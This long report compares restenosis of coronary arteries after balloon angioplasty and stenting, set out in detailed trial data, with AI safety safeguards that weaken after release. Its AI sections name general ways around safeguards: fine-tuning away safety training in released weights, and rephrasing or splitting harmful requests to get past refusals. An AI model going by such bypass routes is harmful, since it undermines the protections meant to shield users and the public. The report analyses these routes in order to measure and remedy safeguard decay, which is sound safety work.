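# Restenosis after angioplasty as a model for AI safeguards that weaken after release

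## Restenosis, AI safeguards and the terms of the comparison

Restenosis is the renewed narrowing of an artery that doctors have already opened. It is the main weakness of balloon angioplasty, a treatment for heart disease in which a doctor widens a narrowed artery by inflating a small balloon inside it. The balloon can restore blood flow within minutes, but many treated arteries lose part of the width they gained over the following months. Cardiologists have spent more than four decades measuring how much and how fast these arteries narrow again, and studying why.

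Before releasing a model, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they put filters and monitoring around it. These measures, called safeguards, are meant to stop an AI system from doing harm. A safeguard that passed its tests at release may protect less well a year later. Restenosis is a well-measured case of a repair that works and is then partly lost, so it may be a guide to whether a safeguard keeps working, what makes it stop, and how anyone would find out.

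### The narrowed artery and the balloon

The coronary arteries supply the heart muscle with blood. In atherosclerosis, fatty and fibrous material builds up in the artery wall and narrows the lumen, the open channel in the middle. Doctors call this narrowing a stenosis and give its severity as the percentage of the diameter lost. The percentage of area lost is larger, because the area of a round channel is proportional to the square of its diameter. An artery that has lost 50% of its diameter keeps only a quarter of its cross-section. A severe stenosis lets too little blood through during effort, and the patient feels angina, a pain in the chest.

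In the mid-1970s such a patient could take drugs or have bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around the narrowing through a vessel from elsewhere in the body. Barton, Grüntzig and colleagues (2014), in *Balloon Angioplasty*, trace the alternative to Charles Dotter, an American radiologist who in 1964 widened a leg artery from the inside with tapered catheters (thin tubes). Dotter's method needed an entry hole as wide as the widest tube. Andreas Grüntzig, a German physician working in Zurich, avoided this by using a balloon that was thin when inserted and widened only at the narrowing. The balloon had to keep its sausage shape under high pressure, and Meier (2017), in *His master's art, Andreas Grüntzig's approach to performing and teaching coronary angioplasty*, recalls that a retired plastics expert across the street suggested heat-treated polyvinyl chloride.

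Grüntzig treated his first coronary patient on 16 September 1977. According to *State of the art*, by Byrne, Capodanno and colleagues, Adolf Bachmann was 38, had a single narrowing in one of the main coronary arteries, and was due for bypass surgery until he met Grüntzig. Grüntzig passed the catheter through the arteries to the narrowing, inflated a balloon 3 mm wide, deflated it and pulled it back. The X-ray screens of the time were too poor to show how well this had worked, so he compared the blood pressure on the two sides of the narrowing. After two inflations, the pressure beyond it had returned to normal. "Everyone was surprised about the ease of the procedure," he wrote in a 1984 recollection, which the German Cardiac Society (DGK) quotes in *Andreas Grüntzig*.

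*Nonoperative dilatation of coronary-artery stenosis* (1979) reported 32 successes among his first 50 patients. Five of the 50 needed an emergency bypass. In the 32 successful cases, the mean stenosis fell from 84% to 34%, so some narrowing remained even after successful treatment. If both figures refer to diameter, the artery's open cross-section grew from about 3% of normal to about 44%.

### The weakness of a successful procedure

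Grüntzig and Turina (1980), in *Percutaneous transluminal coronary angioplasty; two years' experience*, reported seven recurrences among 60 initial successes, or 12%. Only 42 of the 60 had returned for any follow-up examination, and seven of 42 is 17%. A later study, *Ten-year completed follow-up of percutaneous transluminal coronary angioplasty*, traced all 169 patients Grüntzig had treated in Zurich, 133 of them successfully, and put restenosis at 31% by six months. The later figure covers more patients, so the two are not strictly comparable, but short and incomplete follow-up in the earlier study probably explains much of the difference.

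Cardiologists usually define restenosis as a blockage of at least half the artery's diameter at follow-up. *Restenosis of Stented Coronary Arteries*, a chapter in the online medical reference StatPearls, puts the rate at 32 to 55% of all angioplasties before the use of stents. Stents are metal mesh tubes left in the artery to hold it open. Nearly two decades after Bachmann's treatment, the review *Restenosis after coronary angioplasty* (1995) still called restenosis the procedure's "major disadvantage", found no effective treatment for it, and described gene therapy as the hope for the medium term. The large reduction came instead from stents, and then from stents that release a drug.

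Bachmann did well. He never needed a bypass, and almost four decades later Meier found him free of symptoms on an exercise test. But he did need three more catheter treatments. In 2000 doctors placed a stent upstream of the site Grüntzig had treated, and within months the stent had narrowed and needed treatment with a balloon. He had another procedure in 2014. Whether the 1977 repair lasted depends on whether it is judged by the treated site, the whole artery or the patient's health.

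### How an AI model is made and released

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer trains the same weights further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and on ratings of the model's answers. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model's own behaviour safer, for instance by teaching it to decline a request for help with a weapon.

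According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers therefore do much of their work on capability at the same stage as they train the model to behave safely, and they adjust the same model weights for both. There is "no firewall" between capability and safety, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Training that overwrites old abilities can also overwrite safety training.

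Other safeguards sit outside the weights. A guardrail model is a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After release, the developer's staff and software monitor for misuse and can close an account or change a filter. The developer can also replace the model with an updated version. In its Second Key Update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the use of safeguards at several of these stages as defence-in-depth, meant to limit the damage when any single one fails.

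Who can remove a safeguard depends on where the model runs. When a company runs the model on its own computers, users reach it only through the company's filters. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the filters or monitoring, and the company cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also weaken the model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training the model further on a small set of examples.

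The weights of most released models stay fixed between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative summarizes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations don't change the weights, so a chatbot that recalls a user's name is retrieving it from stored text. The developer may use feedback to train and test a new version, but the weights change in discrete steps, and outsiders often cannot tell when. The software around the model can change between these updates.

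An artery is living tissue and changes on its own, but a frozen model does not. If a frozen model causes more harm in June than it did in January, the cause must be its inputs, the software around it or the people using it. Continual learning, in which the weights would change during use, would remove this difference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models. The Initiative worries that a model that learns from satisfied users could come to refuse less and less, even if no one attacks it.

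### Hazard

The total number of failures so far is a poor sign of whether a fix is getting weaker, because that total can only rise. Hazard, the rate of new failures among cases that have not yet failed, is more informative.

If the 31% applies to all 133 successes among the Zurich patients, for example, about 41 patients had restenosis by six months and 92 did not. Spread evenly over the period, this is a hazard of about 6% a month. Restenosis appeared in only eight of those 92 patients over the next nine and a half years, a hazard of about 0.08% a month. The hazard was therefore some 75 times lower, although the total number of patients with restenosis rose from 41 to 49. This calculation leaves out deaths, and the researchers followed the later years through interviews and records of procedures and coronary events, which would miss a narrowing that caused no trouble. Such gaps make the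 late hazard look too low, but they would have to be very large to explain a drop of this size.

A falling hazard does not prove that each surviving repair grew stronger, because the fragile ones may have failed first. The total number of failures can also rise without any safeguard growing weaker. Suppose a safeguard lets through 1% of harmful requests, independently each time, and each person in a group keeps trying until they succeed. Within 100 attempts, about 63% of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will have succeeded, even though the hazard stayed at 1% per attempt.

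### Three ways a fix stops holding

An artery's stretched wall can undo angioplasty by springing back or shrinking, which removes the width the balloon created. Similarly, further training can undo an AI safeguard by shifting the model's weights away from the safe behaviour that earlier training put into them.

A fix can also stay intact while the conditions around it change. Eight of the Zurich patients had late restenosis at the treated site, while 31 had disease that progressed in untreated segments. An AI model likewise encounters requests, tools and users that its developer never tested it on, a difference known as distribution shift. Some of those users deliberately try to get around its safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that people can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

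Finally, a fix can provoke a reaction that works against it. The balloon injures the artery wall as it stretches it. According to StatPearls, restenosis may be an excessive reaction to that injury, in which healing produces new tissue inside the artery. A safeguard might have a comparable effect if it caused harm of its own or drove people towards less protected systems.

Repeating the original measurement helps distinguish these cases. If a model now fails safety tests that it passed at release, under the same settings, something has undone the fix. If it still passes but harm in actual use has risen, either the conditions have changed or the safeguard has provoked a reaction, probably. Telling which requires a comparison with similar use without the safeguard. The categories overlap more in an artery, because tissue that grows in reaction to the balloon also undoes the widening.

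### What the analogy has to match

This report constructs the comparison between restenosis and AI safeguards. Searches of preprints and the wider web found no published work that uses restenosis as a model for safeguards that weaken. Some papers from 2026 borrow a neighbouring medical idea, iatrogenesis, which means harm caused by treatment. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) applies it to models that withhold medical information from patients but give it to doctors. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) and *Alignment Backfire* (2026) apply it to safety measures that disturb the behaviour of groups of AI agents. Iatrogenesis covers harmful reactions to treatment, but not a benefit that simply fades.

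There is no earlier literature to rely on, so this report has to justify the analogy itself. The analogy is useful only if the two cases match in mechanism, time course, measurement and remedy. A shared pattern of early success and later loss is not enough, because nearly every failed repair fits it.

Mechanism is the hardest of the four to match. The injured wall causes the artery to narrow again, so something in the AI case must cause the safeguard to weaken. Frozen weights cannot do this. Developers who retrain a model can, and so can users who adapt to a filter, but unlike smooth muscle cells, they act on purpose.

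The medical record clearly shows that most restenosis occurs within six months of angioplasty and little occurs afterwards. There is no advance reason to expect the weakening of AI safeguards to depend on elapsed time. It may depend instead on rounds of training or the number of attempts to bypass them. A developer who relied on the analogy might expect few failures after the first six months and stop checking, which could do real damage.

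Measuring a decline requires giving nearly everyone the same test before and after. Rapold, David and colleagues re-examined 98% of 268 first-time angioplasty patients at the Montreal Heart Institute with follow-up angiography, an X-ray image of the artery, which they considered the most accurate way to assess restenosis. Showing that a safeguard has lost a third of its effect would require a baseline and a repeat test of similar quality. The baseline is weaker for AI because test results from before release do not reliably predict risk in use.

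The test of remedy is whether knowing how one kind of fix fails helps anyone repair the other. In coronary arteries, that knowledge led to better treatment. StatPearls gives restenosis rates of 32 to 55% before stents, 17 to 41% with bare-metal stents, and under 10% with stents that release a drug against tissue growth. To be of practical use, the analogy should point to measures for AI that likewise act on the cause of safeguards weakening, and those measures should work when tried.

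## How an artery narrows again after a balloon

A balloon widens a coronary artery by stretching it and tearing the fatty and fibrous plaque in its wall, along with the tissue around the plaque. The plaque stays in place. The artery has three layers, separated by sheets of elastic fibres. The inner layer, the intima, has a lining one cell thick called the endothelium. The middle layer, the media, is mostly smooth muscle, and the outer layer, the adventitia, is connective tissue. The balloon strains all of these layers, and three processes then reverse part of the widening. Recoil occurs within minutes, while negative remodelling and neointimal hyperplasia develop over months.

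### Recoil

The elastic sheets contain elastin, a protein that springs back after stretching, so recoil needs no activity by living cells. In 1990 Rensing, Hermans and colleagues measured recoil at 151 narrowings in 136 patients. They compared the cross-section of the fully inflated balloon with the narrowest cross-section of the artery minutes after the doctor withdrew the balloon. On average, the opening measured 1.1 mm² before treatment, the inflated balloon 5.2 mm², and the opening afterwards 2.8 mm². The loss of 2.4 mm² was nearly half of the balloon's cross-section and well over half of the area it had added. *Understanding and managing in-stent restenosis* (Buccheri, Piraino and colleagues, 2016) reports a slightly lower figure, a loss of up to 40% of the lumen area between a few seconds and a few minutes after the balloon deflates.

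Balloons wider than the artery produced more recoil, about 0.84 mm compared with 0.64 mm for other balloons, as expected of an elastic material. A bigger balloon therefore enlarges the opening less than proportionally. Arteries with little plaque also recoiled more. Rensing and colleagues suggest that this is because thick plaques tear more often and a badly torn wall cannot spring back.

Researchers disagreed about whether recoil continues after the procedure. Nobuyoshi, Kimura and colleagues (1988), in *Restenosis after successful percutaneous transluminal coronary angioplasty*, found that the average width at the treated site fell from 1.91 mm just after treatment to 1.72 mm the next day. But Rensing's team re-examined 18 narrowings after 24 hours and found almost no change. Serruys, Foley and colleagues (1993), in *Restenosis revisited*, report a difference of only 0.007 mm across 110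 narrowings, and *Absence of detectable delayed elastic recoil* (1993) reached the same conclusion. In the last two studies, doctors gave nitrates, drugs that relax the muscle in the artery wall, before taking the images. In Nobuyoshi's study, the average width had recovered to 1.86 mm by one month, so a temporary tightening of that muscle may explain the narrowing seen the day after treatment.

If recoil ends within minutes, it is over before cardiologists take the "just after treatment" image, so it reduces the acute gain and contributes little or nothing to late loss. Measured against the inflated balloon, an artery loses nearly half its opening almost at once, but the usual baseline, taken a few minutes later, excludes that loss.

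### Negative remodelling

Over the following months the whole artery can change size, which cardiologists call remodelling, or negative remodelling when the artery shrinks. Ordinary angiography cannot detect this directly, because the dye fills only the channel, or lumen. The lumen looks equally narrow on the X-ray whether the wall has moved inwards or new tissue has filled the space. Researchers tell these apart with intravascular ultrasound, in which a small probe on a catheter images the wall from inside the artery. They measure the area within the outer elastic sheet to get the size of the whole vessel, then subtract the area of the lumen to get the amount of plaque and other tissue.

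The shrinkage seems to start in the adventitia, though its cause is less well established than the shrinkage itself. After the injury, some of the adventitia's fibroblasts, the cells that maintain connective tissue, turn into myofibroblasts, which can contract and produce a lot of collagen, the main structural protein of scars. According to one hypothesis, the myofibroblasts attach to the collagen and pull it into a band that tightens around the artery. The evidence from animals is contradictory. In some experiments, treatments that reduced collagen left arteries wider, but in others the wider arteries contained more collagen. How the collagen fibres link to one another may matter more than how many there are.

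Kimura and colleagues (1997), in *Remodeling of human coronary arteries undergoing coronary angioplasty or atherectomy*, took ultrasound images of arteries treated with a balloon or by atherectomy, a procedure that cuts plaque away. The vessels typically expanded in the first month and shrank between one month and six. By six months the lumen was on average smaller than just after treatment. Nobuyoshi's X-ray measurements show a similar pattern, with recovery between the first day and one month and a sharp fall by three months. A doctor who checked these arteries only at one month would have missed the later narrowing.

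### Neointimal hyperplasia

New tissue grows inside the artery because ordinary wound healing goes too far. The balloon strips away endothelium and tears the media, which exposes the deeper wall to blood. Platelets, the cell fragments that start clotting, stick to the exposed surface, and white blood cells follow. *The effects of stenting on coronary endothelium from a molecular biological view* describes how the platelets release platelet-derived growth factor and other substances that attract smooth muscle cells and make them divide. The stretching also activates these cells. They normally contract and relax to adjust the artery's width, but once activated they multiply, move into the intima and produce extracellular matrix, the material between cells. The cells and matrix form a new layer, the neointima, which narrows the lumen.

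In the early 1990s, researchers still disagreed about where the cells came from. Serruys and colleagues describe two sets of experiments in pigs. In one, a clot formed at the injured site, new endothelium covered it within three or four days, and from the sixth day multiplying cells colonized it from the lumen side inwards. In the other, researchers examined arteries at intervals from one to 28 days and found little or no clot, but saw cells moving out of the torn media. The first group had used stents extensively, which reliably produce clots in pigs, while the second had only overstretched the artery with a balloon. The second account is probably the better guide to an artery treated with a balloon alone.

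Pigs with more severe damage to the artery wall grew more new tissue, roughly in proportion. In animals and in human arteries examined after death, the tissue peaks before six months and then shrinks, according to evidence collected by Hatrick, Ormiston and colleagues in *Very late changes in the dilated lesion following coronary balloon angioplasty*.

### Shrinkage against growth

Until the mid-1990s most researchers blamed late loss on the new tissue, because animal experiments and autopsies showed plenty of it. Bangalore and Mauri, in *Late loss in a disappearing frame of reference*, recount how ultrasound studies then challenged this explanation. Mintz and colleagues (1996), in *Arterial remodeling after coronary angioplasty*, examined 212 narrowings with ultrasound after treatment and again at follow-up. They found that the vessel's shrinkage accounted for more of the lost lumen than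 tissue growth did. Bangalore and Mauri put the share due to shrinkage at up to 70 to 80%.

Costa, Kozuma and colleagues (2001), in *Three dimensional intravascular ultrasonic assessment of the local mechanism of restenosis*, report that early studies attributed 50 to 70% of the narrowing to shrinkage of the artery, but note that these studies were retrospective. Those studies may have included too many patients who returned because of symptoms, and so too many badly shrunken arteries. In two later prospective studies, one of them Kimura's, the average narrowing after balloon treatment came mainly from an increase in plaque, which on ultrasound includes new tissue.

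Costa's own study suggests how both findings can be right. The researchers divided the treated arteries of 13 patients into 111 slices, each 2 mm long, and measured every slice after treatment and six months later. Across all slices, the lumen lost an average of 1.6 mm³. Plaque grew by 1.9 mm³ and the vessel enlarged slightly, so on average plaque growth accounts for the whole loss. But the vessel enlarged in 52 slices and shrank in 44, often in the same patient. Where it enlarged, it made room for the new tissue. Changes in the lumen correlated much more strongly with changes in vessel size (0.56) than with changes in plaque (−0.26). At the point of greatest loss in each artery, the vessel had shrunk by 2.9 mm³ and plaque had grown by 3.2 mm³, so the two contributed almost equally.

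Thirteen patients is a very small sample, and slices of one artery are not independent. Still, the result fits a pig experiment, *Inhibition of vascular remodelling in a porcine coronary injury model*. In its untreated animals, thickening of the intima accounted for 51% of late loss and remodelling for 49%. Both processes narrow the lumen, and the response of the vessel wall largely determines whether a given amount of new tissue does harm. A drug that only stopped cells from multiplying would not treat the shrinkage. A stent props the wall open but provokes more tissue growth.

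### Most of the loss comes within three months

Nobuyoshi's study remains one of the best records of when restenosis happens, because the researchers scheduled angiography for 229 patients whether or not they had symptoms. The examinations took place on the day after treatment, at one, three and six months, and at one year. The middle column below gives the share of patients with restenosis by each date, adjusted for those who left the study. The last column converts these shares to a hazard, spread evenly over the months since the previous examination.

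| Time after treatment | Restenosis so far | New cases per month among patients without restenosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.7% | about 13% |
| 3 months | 43.0% | about 19% |
| 6 months | 49.4% | about 4% |
| 1 year | 52.5% | about 1% |

The hazard peaks in the second and third months and then falls sharply. If it had stayed at 19% a month, only about 8% of patients would have been free of restenosis after a year, but 47.5% were. The examination dates make the timing of the peak look slightly more precise than it was, because an artery found to be narrowed at three months could have crossed the threshold at any time after the one-month visit. However, Serruys and his colleagues examined patients at one, two, three and four months and found nearly the same course.

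The average widths seem to level off even more abruptly. Among 149 patients whom Nobuyoshi's team followed for at least six months, the treated site averaged 1.66 mm at both three and six months. Among 73 followed for a year, it averaged 1.65 mm at six months and 1.66 mm at twelve. But these are selected groups. All 219 patients examined at three months averaged 1.43 mm, so the 70 who were not followed further must have averaged only about 0.94 mm. Many of them had presumably had a second procedure. The plateau therefore comes from arteries that had done fairly well in the first three months, and it is weak evidence of how the worst ones would have developed without further treatment. The restenosis percentages are more reliable evidence that the process slows down.

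### Acute gain, late loss and the loss index

Counting cases of restenosis reduces each artery to a yes or a no. In the early 1990s Richard Kuntz and Donald Baim, cardiologists in Boston, proposed working with three measured widths instead: before treatment, just after it and at follow-up. Acute gain is the rise from the first width to the second, and late loss is the fall from the second to the third. Dividing late loss by acute gain gives the loss index, the share of the improvement that is lost. The width at follow-up is then

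width before + (1 − loss index) × acute gain.

Across groups of patients, arteries that gain more width also tend to lose more afterward. The table compares a modest opening with a generous one in an artery that has narrowed from its normal width of 3.0 mm to 0.9 mm, assuming a loss index of 0.47.

| | Opened to 2.1 mm | Opened to 2.8 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Acute gain | 1.2 mm | 1.9 mm |
| Late loss | 0.56 mm | 0.89 mm |
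| Width at follow-up | 1.54 mm | 1.91 mm |
| Narrowing at follow-up | 49% | 36% |

The artery with the larger gain loses 0.33 mm more and still ends up 0.37 mm wider. Cardiologists summed this up as "the bigger the better". This rule holds as long as the loss index stays below one, because the artery then keeps part of any extra width. With an index of 0.47, an extra 0.1 mm gained during the procedure leaves the artery about 0.05 mm wider at follow-up.

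A larger opening later loses more width, partly because a harder stretch does more injury, and more injury brings more tissue. Costa and colleagues likewise found that plaque grew more in slices with a larger lumen after treatment. Some of the correlation between gain and loss is an artefact, however, because both are calculated from the width just after treatment. If a technician measures that width 0.2 mm too large, both come out 0.2 mm too large. The rule also has a practical limit, since an oversized balloon produces more recoil and can tear the artery badly. The figure of 0.47 is a group average and can't be used to predict what any one artery will do.

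Judged by late loss alone, the modest opening would look better because it lost only 0.56 mm, but it left the patient with the narrower artery. Bangalore and Mauri warn that late loss is a fair basis for comparison in trials of new stents only if the treatments achieved the same initial gain. Similarly, an AI safety method that loses little under further training may have added little to begin with. Persistence, the share of a safety gain that remains after later training, is one minus the loss index, so an index of 0.47 corresponds to a persistence of 53%.

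It also shows how much depends on the 50% cutoff. The artery opened to 2.1 mm ends at 49% and doesn't count as restenosis, but if it had been opened to 2.0 mm, it would have ended at 51% and counted, though no patient could feel the difference. The cutoff would be less arbitrary if arteries fell into two natural groups, those that narrow again and those that don't. A team at Emory University in Atlanta reported two such groups, using doctors' estimates of the narrowing from angiograms. Serruys and his colleagues then looked at computer measurements of 1,445 narrowings in two large trials and found a single bell-shaped curve. Most arteries lost some width, a few lost a great deal, and some gained. They concluded that restenosis is a matter of degree, and that the Emory doctors had probably misjudged cases close to 50%.

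As Serruys and colleagues acknowledge, a single curve is weaker evidence of a single process than it looks. They imagined a population with two groups, one with no average loss and one that loses 0.5 mm on average, with realistic variation in each. Added together, the two groups form one hump, somewhat stretched to one side, and measurement error blurs it further. The data therefore cannot rule out two underlying processes, but they show no gap, at 50% or anywhere else, where a natural cut-off could go. Doctors still need a cut-off to decide whether to treat an artery again, and the restenosis rate they report depends on the cut-off they choose.

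### Seventeen years in Auckland

Few researchers have followed balloon-treated arteries for more than a few years. The longest record comes from Green Lane Hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, where doctors successfully treated 127 consecutive patients between 1981 and 1986. Hatrick and colleagues report on 59 treated narrowings in 47 of these patients, who had angiography about seven months, 4.5 years and 17 years after treatment. The technicians used the same X-ray angles each time, and one person made all the measurements.

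The average narrowing was 36% at seven months, 26% at 4.5 years and 35% at 17 years. The arteries regained some of the width they had lost early on, without further treatment at the site, and then slowly lost it again. Sites with the worst narrowing at seven months recovered the most, while those with less than 30% narrowing hardly changed. Some of that contrast would appear even if the arteries had not changed, because sites that look worst on one measurement tend to look better on the next. That effect cannot easily explain the ten-point improvement in the whole group's average.

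The recovery has two plausible explanations, and both could be true. The scar may shrink as it matures, with fewer active cells and less matrix. The early narrowing may also correct itself. Blood flows faster through a narrow section and drags harder on the wall, and arteries tend to widen in response until the drag returns to normal. Cardiologists now see a similar widening after treatment with drug-coated balloons. In *Predictors of late lumen enlargement after drug-coated balloon angioplasty*, Yamamoto, Hara and colleagues attribute part of that treatment's low restenosis rate to this widening.

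The later narrowing looks like a different process. Pathologists who examined balloon-treated arteries more than ten years after treatment found foam cells, which are immune cells full of fat, under a thin fibrous cap. This is ordinary atherosclerosis, the disease that had originally narrowed the arteries. Between 4.5 and 17 years, 20 of the 59 sites narrowed by more than the measurement error, five widened, and the rest showed no clear change.

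These averages come from a favourable selection of patients. Of the 84 who had both earlier examinations, 21 died before the last one, 12 of them from heart disease, and problems at the treated site may have caused some of those deaths. The researchers also left out anyone who had needed another procedure on the same artery, which removes many of the worst early failures. The study therefore provides good evidence that moderate narrowing can partly reverse but little evidence about severe restenosis. Treatment also changed over the course of the study, and by the end 80% of the patients were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. The late narrowing might have been worse without them.

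Even allowing generously for the missing patients, the narrowing was very far from steady. The sites in Nobuyoshi's study lost 0.48 mm in three months, a pace that would have closed them within a year. Those in Auckland lost 0.33 mm between 4.5 and 17 years, about seventy times slower, after a period of widening.

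## What stents and drug coatings prevent

A bare-metal stent counters recoil and shrinkage by holding the artery open. The doctor moves a collapsed steel mesh tube, mounted on a balloon, into the narrowing and inflates the balloon, which expands the tube and presses it into the artery wall. The steel keeps its expanded shape, so the wall can't spring back when the balloon comes out or pull inwards much over the following months.

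New tissue still grows after stenting, and more of it than after a balloon alone. The steel keeps pressing on the injured wall, and the body reacts to it as a foreign object. According to StatPearls, a layer of smooth muscle cells and matrix is visible over the struts (the thin bars of the mesh) about two weeks after the procedure. The narrowing peaks at three to six months and changes little after a year. *A Randomized, Multicenter Trial Comparing a New, Low-Pressure Stent* (Brener, Midei and colleagues, 2003) therefore attributes the stent's lower restenosis rate to a larger opening at the start and the absence of recoil and shrinkage, not to less tissue growth.

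### The 1994 trials

Two randomized trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* tested whether the larger opening outweighed the extra tissue. *A comparison of balloon-expandable-stent implantation with balloon angioplasty* (Serruys, de Jaegere and colleagues, 1994) reports the BENESTENT trial, which assigned 520 patients with stable angina and a single narrowing to a stent or to a balloon alone. *A randomized comparison of coronary-stent placement and balloon angioplasty* (Stent Restenosis Study Investigators, 1994) reports the STRESS trial, which made the same comparison in 410 patients. The table gives average widths at the narrowest point. The late loss is the difference between the two averages.

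| | Just after treatment | At follow-up | Late loss | Restenosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BENESTENT, stent | 2.48 mm | 1.82 mm | 0.66 mm | 22% |
| BENESTENT, balloon | 2.05 mm | 1.73 mm | 0.32 mm | 32% |
| STRESS, stent | 2.49 mm | 1.74 mm | 0.75 mm | 32% |
| STRESS, balloon | 1.99 mm | 1.56 mm | 0.43 mm | 42% |

The stented arteries lost roughly twice as much width as the others and still ended up wider. In BENESTENT they were 0.43 mm wider at first and 0.09 mm wider at the end, a final difference small enough to be chance. In STRESS the difference shrank from 0.50 mm to 0.18 mm. Most of the extra width from the stent was therefore gone within months. In STRESS, even the loss index was worse with a stent, at about 0.44 compared with 0.35.

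Restenosis was ten percentage points lower with a stent in both trials, so doctors had to place about ten stents to prevent one case. The benefit to patients was less certain. In BENESTENT, 20% of the stent group and 30% of the balloon group died, had a stroke or heart attack, or needed bypass surgery or another procedure at the treated site. The stent group did better mainly because fewer of them needed a second angioplasty. The difference in STRESS was smaller and could have been due to chance. After a year, 75% of the stent patients and 70% of the balloon patients had avoided death, a heart attack and any further procedure, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Stent Restenosis Study I* (2010).

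At the time, stents also led to more complications and longer hospital stays. In BENESTENT, 13.5% of the stent patients needed surgery or a blood transfusion because of damage to the blood vessel where the catheter went in, compared with 3.1% of the other patients. The stent patients stayed in hospital for 8.5 days, compared with 3.1 days for the others. US regulators still approved the Palmaz-Schatz stent, the one used in STRESS, in August 1994. According to PCRonline's *The Bare Metal Stent*, the stated purpose was to reduce restenosis after balloon angioplasty.

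### Frame, polymer and drug

Engineers then tried to reduce restenosis further by changing the stent's metal, mesh shape and coating. *Coronary Stents*, a review of stent design, describes these changes as insufficient. Coatings of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, reduced clots but not restenosis. Drugs given to the whole body had also failed in controlled trials. But by holding the artery wall open, the stent had reduced the problem to tissue growth in a known place over a known few months, and the stent itself could carry a drug there.

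A drug-eluting stent has a metal frame, a drug that stops cells from multiplying, and a carrier that holds the drug, usually a polymer. *Stent Thrombosis and Restenosis with Contemporary Drug-Eluting Stents* reports that first-generation stents had stainless steel struts 130 to 150 micrometres thick. Newer stents use cobalt or platinum alloys with struts thinner than 100 micrometres, partly so that the artery's lining can grow over them sooner. Slow healing contributed to late clots in first-generation stents.

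The carrier is necessary because the body clears these drugs quickly, while the tissue keeps growing for weeks. *A Randomized Comparison of a Sirolimus-Eluting Stent with a Standard Stent* (Morice, Serruys and colleagues, 2002) describes an early solution. The manufacturer mixed the drug sirolimus into a polymer and spread a layer five thousandths of a millimetre thick over the steel, with 140 micrograms of drug per square centimetre. It then added a drug-free layer of polymer on top to slow the drug's release. About 80% of the dose came out within 30 days.

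Sirolimus is an antifungal compound that doctors also use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs. It enters the cell and attaches to a protein called FKBP-12, and together they block mTOR, an enzyme that drives growth. The cell then stops before copying its DNA, which it must do to divide. *Patient with Recent Coronary Artery Stent Requiring Major Non Cardiac Surgery* adds that sirolimus preserves p27, a protein that holds division back and that a cell normally breaks down before dividing. According to *Evolutions in Cardiovascular Implants*, sirolimus stops cells from multiplying without poisoning them. Everolimus and zotarolimus, two later related drugs, work the same way but dissolve better in fat and so spread more evenly through the tissue.

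Paclitaxel, a cancer drug, acts later in the cell cycle. A dividing cell separates its two sets of DNA using protein fibres called microtubules, which it must keep building up and taking apart. Paclitaxel locks these fibres in place, so the cell cannot finish dividing and may die, as *Translation in cardiovascular stents and occluders* explains. In a direct comparison among 1,012 patients, restenosis appeared in 6.6% of those with sirolimus stents and 11.7% of those with paclitaxel stents, though only about half of the patients had follow-up angiography.

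Both stents deliver a limited amount of drug. The sirolimus stent runs out after about 60 days, leaving a bare-metal stent with a polymer coating. The paclitaxel stent releases about a tenth of its drug in the first ten days and keeps the rest in the polymer indefinitely, where it has no effect on the artery. Neither stent can release more drug if tissue starts to grow again in the second year.

A limited dose of the drug is enough, at least at first, because the cells that cause narrowing multiply early. Narrowing in a bare-metal stent is worst at three to six months, when a sirolimus stent has already released nearly all its drug, but much of the growth happens before it shows on an X-ray. Morice and colleagues attribute the drug's effect to its presence while the cells are multiplying fastest. A temporary safeguard on an AI model would have the same advantage only if the pressure on it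 also eased, which may not happen once the weights are public.

### RAVEL and SIRIUS

Morice and colleagues tested the sirolimus stent in the RAVEL trial, in which 238 patients at 19 medical centres received either that stent or an identical-looking one without the drug. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Each patient had one fairly short, previously untreated narrowing. Both kinds of stent widened the arteries from about 0.9 mm to 2.4 mm. Six months later, the arteries averaged 1.64 mm with standard stents and 2.42 mm with sirolimus stents. The average late loss was 0.80 mm with the standard stent and −0.01 mm, effectively zero, with sirolimus. Restenosis occurred in 26.6% of the standard group and none of the sirolimus group.

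Ultrasound examinations of 95 patients show that the difference came from tissue growth inside the stents. New tissue took up 29% of the space inside the standard stents, but only 1% inside the sirolimus stents. The stents and the arteries around them had about the same volume in both groups, so the frame held the artery open equally well with or without the drug.

Although restenosis fell from 27% to zero, some arteries in the sirolimus group still narrowed, but none came near the cutoff. The arteries' normal width averaged about 2.6 mm, so an artery opened to 2.4 mm had to lose about 1.1 mm before it counted as restenosis. Arteries in the standard group lost an average of 0.80 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.53 mm. If the losses followed a bell curve, just under 30% of the arteries would have lost enough, which is close to the 26.6% observed. With sirolimus, the average loss was near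 zero and the standard deviation was 0.33 mm, and the same calculation gives fewer than one artery in a thousand. Only about 105 patients in that group had the follow-up X-ray, so a true restenosis rate of 2 or 3% could have produced no cases.

The table applies these losses to the artery from the earlier example, which has a normal width of 3.0 mm and a narrowing of 0.9 mm. The first row repeats that example's modest balloon result. The other two rows assume that a stent opens the artery to 2.8 mm and that the artery then loses the average amount measured in RAVEL.

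| | Just after treatment | Late loss | At follow-up | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon alone | 2.1 mm | 0.56 mm | 1.54 mm | 49% |
| Bare-metal stent | 2.8 mm | 0.80 mm | 2.00 mm | 33% |
| Sirolimus stent | 2.8 mm | −0.01 mm | 2.81 mm | 6% |

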